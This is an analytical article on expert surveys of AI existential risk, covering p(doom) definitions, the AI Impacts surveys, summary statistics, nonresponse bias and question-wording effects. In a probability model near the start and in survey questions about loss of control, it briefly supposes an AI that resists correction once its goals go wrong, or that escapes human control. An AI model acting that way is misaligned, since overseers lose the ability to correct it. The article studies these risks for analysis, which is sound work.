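# Expert opinion on AI existential risk and on formal safety guarantees

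## What the experts are asked, and the terms used

Expert opinion on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from surveys, forecasting tournaments, polls, open letters and interviews. Most of it is about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable, irreversible disaster. Much less of it is about whether anyone could prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, rather than only test it and find no faults.

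An answer to one of these two questions does not settle the other, though people often, and understandably, run them together. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), a study of how much risk faster economic growth could justify, mentions calls for "provably safe" systems from writers who doubt that current machine learning can give very advanced AI the right goals. But a researcher can put the risk at 30% and think proofs hopeless for such systems, while another can put it near zero and still want proofs for the software that flies aircraft. So a survey that finds experts worried is no evidence that they favour proofs.

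Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification under stated assumptions. Tests cover only the cases someone tries, while a proof covers every case the specification and assumptions describe, but no others.

### Outcomes, dates and conditions

Extinction means that no humans remain. Disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control over their own future. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or disempowerment that is permanent and severe.

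"Catastrophe" alone can mean something much less severe than "existential catastrophe". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, such as the Black Death. By that definition, a pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if civilisation rebuilt. They also count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. Unless a survey question defines "existential catastrophe", some respondents will include such a regime and others will think only of extinction.

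P(doom) is a loose, informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner first explain it as the probability of human extinction within the 21st century, but later in the same paper they also count permanent disempowerment as doom. They distinguish p(doom) from p(doom|TAI), the probability of doom given that transformative AI arrives, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans.

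That condition matters a good deal, and their model shows how much. It has four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it then takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that an AI whose goals were right at first resists correction when they later go wrong (p₄). Doom can come by either of two routes, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

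Someone who answers 50% to all four gets 12.5% from the first route and 6.25% from the second, about 19% in all. The same person, with the same beliefs, would answer 37.5% if asked for the probability of doom given that transformative AI arrives, because that condition sets p₁ to 1.

Two figures can just as easily differ because they cover different outcomes or time spans. The largest surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and sees no danger from AI without it. If it does arrive by then, she gives an eventual existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She expects half of such catastrophes to be extinctions, and half of those extinctions to happen by 2100. Her probability that AI makes humans extinct by 2100 is then 0.5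 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Either this figure or the 20% could be reported as her p(doom).

Surveys differ in the period they ask about and in what they tell respondents to assume. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and to judge its effect on humanity "in the long run", with no end date. They compare their results with those of a forecasting tournament that asked about extinction by 2100 without telling participants to assume HLMI would exist. The different questions may explain part of any gap between the two sets of answers.

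### Who counts as an expert

The mass surveys recruit people who have published at the big machine-learning conferences. These researchers are easy to list and email, and they know the technology well, but they may not know much about its long-run effects. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and only about 10% of the respondents reported having thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

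Safety specialists, whose job is to study and reduce the risks, have usually done that thinking. But they are a self-selected group, because people who find the danger negligible have little reason to make a career of studying it. Their average answer is therefore weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks. Staff at AI companies see systems before the public does and know something of their employers' plans, but their pay depends on the products they are being asked about.

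Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. Many have no background in AI. Their record is evidence that they judge probabilities well, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so for human extinction, which has never happened and may be many decades away.

The groups overlap. A safety researcher at an AI company who publishes at a machine-learning conference belongs to three of them and may appear in a sample of any of the three.

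### Reading a summary figure

Suppose five people estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. There are at least four common ways to summarize these estimates as one number.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 13.2%. The share who answered 10% or more is two in five, or 40%.

The fourth method pools the answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so the five answers become odds of about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is about 0.036, which converts back to a probability of about 3.5%.

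All four numbers describe the same answers, and the largest is more than eleven times the smallest. They also react to different things:

| Change to one answer | Median | Mean | Pooled odds | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% | 40% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% | 40% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 5% | 13.2% | 1.4% | 40% |
| 10% becomes 9% | 5% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 20% |

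The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate and barely changes with how confident the sceptics are. Pooled odds are sensitive to the sceptics' confidence, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes the whole result zero. A threshold share can halve because one person changed an answer by a percentage point. The median is insensitive to all of this, so it represents the typical respondent fairly well but is a poor measure of how far the others disagree.

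The large surveys show the same spread. On a single question about extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, Grace and colleagues report a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%, with 38% of respondents giving 10% or more. An accurate headline could sound calm or frightening depending on which of these figures it used.

Survey results are also misquoted. An Oxford survey from 2012 and 2013 found a mean probability of 18% for an "existential catastrophe", which Naked Security, the blog of the security company Sophos, reported as *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'* (2015). This mistakes a mean probability for a share of experts. The mean would be 18% if every respondent said 18%, but also if 18% of them were certain of disaster and the rest ruled it out. The same mistake would turn the five answers above, whose mean is 13.2%, into "about one in eight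 experts believes AI will end humanity", although none of the five thought it more likely than not.

### Surveys before 2016

In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, according to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

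For decades afterwards, pollsters mostly asked when human-level AI would arrive. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 voters said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never".

Grace and colleagues' list of earlier expert surveys starts with a 2009 poll of only 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad, human-like ability. *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, the research group that later ran the largest surveys, gives 2040 as the participants' median date for a 50% chance that a machine passes the Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it is human. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that these experts disagreed strongly about when the milestones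 would be reached and even about their order.

In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) describe what they call an informal poll, taken in January 2011 at a conference organised by their own institute in Oxford. It drew 35 answers, and the median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Participants often gave significant probability to both very good and very bad outcomes, a pattern also found in larger surveys since.

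For the most ambitious of these early surveys, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 answers. They defined HLMI as a machine that could match an ordinary person in most lines of work, which is less demanding than the later definition. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

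| Group | Answers / invited | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability, "on balance bad" | Mean probability, "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 / 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 / 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 / 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 / 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
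| All | 170 / 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

The famous 18% is the bottom right-hand figure, and it depends heavily on who replied. Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that the surveyors organised or hosted, and those groups gave the high estimates. If each group counted equally, the mean would be 14%. Among the most-cited authors, perhaps the group in the sample closest to the established field, the mean was 8%, based on 29 people.

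The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and none before 2012. Both figures exclude respondents who ticked "never".

Some of those invited refused on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To learn whether such refusals had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not responded and pressed them by email, and three answered. Their dates for HLMI did not suggest that non-respondents expected it later, but three answers are too few to settle the question, and the comparison covered only the dates, not the chance of catastrophe.

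In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show that the Oxford figures misrepresented the field. He polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a senior group, and asked when they thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni's article in MIT Technology Review had a headline denying that experts think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

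Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell objected that the poll's one question had not asked about a threat. Their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the same magazine. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", while publicly warning of the danger. Etzioni had treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so read a distant date as a lack of concern. Dafoe and Russell countered that in the Oxford data, more than half of the most-cited authors who replied had given at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. I think they are right about the poll. But their own figure combines "on balance bad" outcomes with existential catastrophe, and it again comes from only 29 people.

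The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) came the same year and put a close copy of the Oxford outcome question to a far larger pool of machine-learning authors. Its example of an extremely bad result was "human extinction" rather than "existential catastrophe."

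## Large surveys that ask researchers for a probability

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but has published results only from the first three. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon". As of early December 2026, they do not appear to be out.

The newest published answers therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and predate all of today's leading AI systems. Opinion may have changed a lot since then, but the 2023 answers are still a common benchmark. For example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the researchers' answers with those of 241 language models.

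### Who answered, and which questions they got

The 2016 and 2022 waves went to authors who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the biggest machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions. It invited a random half of the eligible authors, about 4,270 people, because another survey team was using the other half. Of these, 738 answered at least some questions, a response rate of 17%.

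AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew on six publication venues instead of two, and on all of their authors instead of half. The survey team found addresses for 20,066 people who had published there in 2022. About 8% of the emails bounced, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. Adding venues seems to have made little difference to the answers. Grace and colleagues report that the HLMI dates given by authors from the two original conferences and from the new venues differed by only about three months.

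The team also tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. The team then made the same offer to everyone, for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes. It offered payment, and described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to attract researchers with no special interest in AI risk. Some critics still doubt that respondents resemble non-respondents.

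AI Impacts gave most questions to a random subset of respondents so that a short questionnaire could cover many topics. A small number of answers to a question therefore usually means that few people saw it, not that many refused to answer. In 2023, for example, 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered a question about extinction within 100 years, and nearly all the others received and answered a different version of it. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and the most-skipped question was answered by 90% of those who saw it.

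### The chance of a catastrophe

Everyone who took the 2023 survey got the slightly altered Oxford question, which asks them to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports the 2022 means below.

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% | 23% | 10% |
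| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 14% | 9% | 5% |

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, dividing researchers into those who believe in the danger and those who do not would misdescribe most of them.

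Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The general version asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what "existential catastrophe" means. The second asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome. The third was the general version limited to the next 100 years. None of the three was conditional on HLMI existing.

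| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 5% or more | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way split, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 58% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | over half | 47% |
| The same, from loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | over half | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | over half | 41% |

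For the three direct questions, Grace and colleagues report only that a majority answered 5% or more, without an exact share.

Respondents asked about a catastrophe from loss of control gave higher probabilities than those asked about AI catastrophe in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so cannot be more probable. The medians, 10% and 5%, make the difference look bigger than it is. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. On the loss-of-control question 51% did so, compared with 47% on the general question.

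The time limit made little difference to the answers. If respondents took it seriously, most of the risk they had in mind falls within the next century. But many of them may have given roughly the figure they would have given without any limit. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody can check this by comparing one person's answers to both.

The five-way question produced a lower mean than any of the direct ones, even though it told respondents to assume HLMI, which should if anything raise the estimate. One possible reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to "extremely bad" meant giving less to another outcome. Another is that the direct questions mention disempowerment, while the five-way question gives only extinction as its example. Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a sign that most people who gave weight to "extremely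 bad" were thinking of extinction or permanent disempowerment. The means fit that reading less well, since the five-way mean of 9% is not much more than half the 16.2% mean from one of the direct questions.

### Why the means are so much higher than the medians

On the general question, the mean is more than three times the median. High estimates pull the mean up further than low ones can pull it down, as in the earlier five-answer example, because an answer can be at most 5 points below a median of 5% but up to 95 points above it.

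The published figures show roughly how high those estimates must be. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so their average is at most 5%. For the overall mean to reach 16.2%, the other half must average at least 27.4%. The middle half of answers also spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more.

On the five-way question, the same calculation gives an average of at least 13% for the upper half of respondents. About one in ten respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 25% or more.

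The surveys don't show whether the high answers came from researchers with strong reasons for alarm or from researchers who wrote 50% to mean "I have no idea". In the first case, the mean adds useful information that the median leaves out. If many of the answers were of the second kind, the mean overstates how worried the field is.

### Changes over time and differences between groups

The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the median for an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023.

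It is harder to say what happened between 2022 and 2023. On the five-way question, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The direct questions hardly moved:

| Question | Answers, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149 | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 162 | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% |

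The 2022 samples for the direct questions are small, but the margin of error on the change in answers to the general question is just under four points either way, so the surveys would probably have detected a fall of five points. The answers to the two questions give conflicting evidence about whether researchers became calmer.

Seniority made little difference in 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome was 58% overall, 59% among those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% among those with more than 10,000. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field. On the direct questions, academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5%. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in North America or Europe.

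People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 9% to the direct questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about the subject. Thinking about it may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

According to an appendix table in Grace and colleagues, 71% of the people who had thought more gave "extremely bad" a probability above 10%. Another table in the same appendix puts that group's median for the same outcome at 5%, and the two figures cannot both be right. The 71% is probably the mistake, because it is hard to reconcile with the 38% for the whole sample.

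A 2019 survey outside the series found less concern. Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 took part. The respondents' median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. As AI Impacts points out, Zhang's team had changed the wording of many questions and the definition of HLMI, so the result does not show that concern dipped between 2016 and 2022. It is still a reason not to treat 5% as the profession's settled view.

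### When machines could do all human work

The surveys ask about the date of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents are asked about HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and others about "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is technically feasible, not whether employers would replace anyone.

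| Combined forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 HLMI dates are based on 1,714 usable answers, and those for full automation on 774. Half of the respondents received three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a number of years for each. The other half received three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. That year is therefore not the middle respondent's date, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls it a median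 estimate.

Between 2016 and 2022, the even-odds date for HLMI moved by only one year. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Neither of these later shifts looks like chance. After trimming the most extreme answers, the average for HLMI among respondents who received fixed probabilities fell by about 12 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 17. The average for full automation fell by about 38 years, but the interval runs from 13 to 62, so the size of that change is much less certain than its direction.

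The two milestones are nearly 70 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it, though they suggest it may partly be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. All three published waves show a gap of more than 60 years.

### The reanalysis of December 2024

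In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 dates. He combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast because he found that writers had reported the earlier date, for HLMI, far more often than the later one, for full automation. He also used the median of the individual curves instead of their mean.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
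|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, full automation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts even odds of full automation at 2110, not the published 2116.)

The new date of 2073 depends a good deal on the choice of median over mean, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this choice is an improvement, so it would be wrong to treat 2073 as the corrected value of 2047. He chose the median largely because it gives the same result whether one combines the years or the probabilities. He could not pool the odds because so many of the individual curves are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year.

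He also replaced the fitted curves with more flexible ones, because the original type cannot always pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Across the whole sample, such errors nearly cancel out, so the new curves barely change the combined forecast.

Adamczewski is most confident about showing how widely respondents differ, a change that does not affect the dates. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, many gave probabilities close to 0% and many others close to 100%, so the average describes a view that few of them hold.

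The reanalysis covers timing, so the risk figures above are still the original ones. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for later waves. If it does, the headline date from the 2024 wave may not be directly comparable with 2047, and readers will need to check whether any difference comes from a change in opinion or in method.

### The arguments for concern, and the priority of safety research

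AI Impacts also asked about two arguments that often lie behind high estimates of risk. The first is that AI doing nearly all research and development would speed up its own improvement, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents in 2023, 29% thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely. For the second, other respondents estimated how long after HLMI it would take for machines to become vastly better than humans at every profession. Their median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty.

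The second argument, from Stuart Russell, is that a system pursuing an objective may push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme, including things people care about, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% considered it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, and 30% less valuable.

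More respondents worried about harms that do not require superhuman machines. Among 1,345 people asked about the next thirty years, 86% thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. 73% thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The question does not separate harms that respondents thought especially likely from those they thought especially severe.

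More researchers support safety research than agree on any one probability. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, compared with now.

| Wave | Answers | Share saying "more" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

In 2023, 34% said "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same" and 8% "less" or "much less". Nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT. The question compares the ideal amount of safety work with the current amount, so a steady 70% answering "more" or "much more" does not necessarily mean that researchers want the same amount as before. If the field had greatly expanded such work, the same answer would mean that they want more of it than they used to.

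The question also bears on formal guarantees, but only slightly. AI Impacts listed "AI-specific formal verification research" as an example of safety research, alongside interpretability research, research on long-term existential risk and policy research. Half of the 2023 respondents saw a fifth example, research on bias, which made no significant difference to their answers. Respondents didn't have to say which kinds of research they wanted more of, so a researcher who wanted more interpretability work but thought proofs were a waste of money could still have answered "much more".

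## How wording and recruitment affect the survey numbers

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys argue that the researchers who answered may not be typical and that the questions may have led them to give higher estimates of risk. Several AI researchers made these complaints about the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in early 2024. Katja Grace replied in the same article and later, at greater length, in AI Impacts' FAQ. Some of her replies succeed, but others address complaints the critics didn't make.

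### The people who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers with working email addresses did not respond to the survey. If their views differ from those of the 2,778 people who did respond, the results have nonresponse bias. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

The 15% response rate was not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but which suggests only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair reason not to blame the low rate on incompetence, but it doesn't rule out bias, since the other surveys may be biased too.

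Suppose 15% of invitees respond and 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, which is close to what happened. Those people make up 6% of all invitees. The true share among all invitees could then be anywhere from 6%, if no non-respondent would have given such an answer, to 91%, if every non-respondent would have. Neither extreme is believable, so the plausible range depends on how far non-respondents are likely to differ from respondents.

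To see whether some groups were more likely to respond, Grace and colleagues looked up the gender, region, citations, career stage and type of employer of random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Invitees with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees overall, and those in Asia were 84% as likely. The paper's abstract describes most groups as responding "at similar rates", which seems to understate these differences.

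These gaps matter only if the missing groups hold different views, and mostly they don't. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median answer. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they are only about a tenth of the field. Researchers who studied in Asia gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so including more of them would raise the overall estimates slightly.

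Such comparisons cannot show whether worried researchers were more likely to answer than others of the same gender, region and seniority, because public records do not include opinions. But the measured gaps give a sense of how large this bias might be. If people with high estimates were over-represented to the same degree that industry researchers were under-represented, 24% of non-respondents would give an estimate of 10% or more, as would 27% of all invitees.

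| Assumption about non-respondents | Share of all invitees at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| They think as respondents do | 40% |
| None would give 10% or more | 6% |
| All would give 10% or more | 91% |
| High estimates are over-represented among respondents, by as much as industry was under-represented | 27% |
| High estimates are under-represented among respondents, by as much as industry was | 62% |
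| One in ten stayed away out of scepticism and would give less than 10%; the rest think as respondents do | 37% |

The last row uses Grace's guess at how many non-respondents declined in order to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, and two of them mentioned this reason. Grace thinks such refusals could make up something like 10% of non-respondents, though probably fewer.

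The claim that the typical AI researcher gives "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance depends on respondents and non-respondents being fairly alike. On the five-way question, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for all invitees is below 5%, though it might fall only to 4% or 3%, which would hardly change the overall picture.

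Some evidence suggests that concern about AI risk did not strongly affect who took the survey. The invitation did not mention risk, although it did include the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. If 40% of those who answered gave an estimate of at least 10%, the share among everyone who opened the survey would still be 34% even if all 492 would have given less than 10%.

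Of the people who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, compared with 73% in 2022, so Grace's reply about dropouts is a much weaker defense of the 2022 figures. In the worst case, where everyone who dropped out in 2022 was less worried than everyone who finished, the median for all who started would be the answer at about the 31st percentile of those who finished.

Grace's best argument is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% on the direct extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. People who have discussed a subject a few times at most are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they are alarmed about it. So AI safety enthusiasts do not explain the 5% median, even if, as Grace suspects, they were more likely than others to take part. However, this comparison does not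 correct for any sceptics who never replied.

A stronger test would be to raise the response rate in a random part of the sample and see whether the answers change. Grace suggests doing something like this by paying some people much more than $50. In the 2023 trial, offering $50 instead of nothing raised the response rate, but Grace and colleagues don't report whether it changed the answers.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people who get fewer emails. The low response rate among highly cited authors supports her claim, although those who answered were about as worried as the other respondents.

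She also complains that AI Impacts does not invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences, which a higher response rate would not fix. None of the four venues added in 2023 specialises in ethics, so the similar answers from their authors are weak evidence of how ethics researchers would respond.

### Do the questions assume too much?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He said almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but thought the survey as a whole focused on how much to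 worry instead of on careful analysis of the risks.

Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Surveys needn't ask only about that, but at least one should include it. That is a good reason to ask, but it does not address Dietterich's suspicion that the wording raises the answers.

The three direct questions do not assume that HLMI will exist, and a respondent who thinks it impossible could answer 0% to any of them. They still produced higher means than the five-way question, which does assume HLMI. The assumption therefore did not create the survey's risk estimates, though they may have other flaws. It does limit what the five-way figure means. A respondent who gives HLMI a one-in-three chance of ever existing and answers 9% is committed to only a 3% risk from HLMI.

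The concern that the questions themselves suggest doom is harder to dismiss. Respondents asked about human extinction may reasonably infer that the organisers take the possibility seriously, and may hesitate to answer zero. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do, or the timeframe.

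The version of the question that named loss of control drew higher answers than the general one, although it covers only part of the same risk. Different people answered each version, so chance may explain some of the gap, but the more vivid description seems to have raised the estimates. If so, the general wording may have raised them too, compared with what people would say about AI's future if nobody mentioned extinction.

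AI Impacts asked half of the respondents about more ordinary harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before asking about extinction. This partly answers the criticism that the whole questionnaire leads up to catastrophe. AI Impacts also invited scepticism directly by asking how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of the 671 people who answered, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", which suggests that respondents felt free to dismiss concerns about AI, at least other people's.

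### The four versions of the extinction question

Only 655 people answered the question about extinction within 100 years because it was one of three direct versions assigned at random. AI Impacts points out that 95% of respondents answered one of the three, and 97% answered the five-way question. Some readers had wrongly concluded from the 655 figure that everyone else avoided the subject.

Grace argues that the four versions of the question support one another, since three had a median answer of 5% and the fourth had 10%. She also points out that anyone who gives 5% for the next hundred years should give at least 5% for all time, so answers to the narrower question also support a general figure of 5% or more.

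This fully rebuts the objection that few people responded. It also shows that small changes in wording don't change the typical answer much. But it is weaker evidence than four independent surveys would be, because each respondent answered two of the four versions, so part of the agreement comes from the same people repeating their views. Similar medians also can't rule out a problem that all four versions share.

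The question wordings share at least two weaknesses. One, which Grace acknowledges, is that none of them asks about extinction alone. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small part of the total. A headline that gives 5% as the chance that AI "wipes out humanity" therefore overstates what respondents said.

The other is that all four versions ask for a number between 0 and 100.

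### Percentages and "1 in X"

The strongest evidence that the answer format matters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report *Forecasting Existential Risks*, which surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute first showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through death by lightning (1 in 300,000), to a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

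| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The often-quoted factor of 750,000 therefore concerns extinction from any cause, not from AI. The experiment also changed both the answer format and the examples, so we cannot tell from it which had the larger effect. Someone who has just read that the chance of death by lightning is 1 in 300,000 may feel that extinction should be less likely than that, whatever the answer format.

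The lower figure isn't obviously closer to what people believe either. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, longer than animals have existed. Few respondents can have meant that. Most of them probably had no settled number in mind and were guided by the question.

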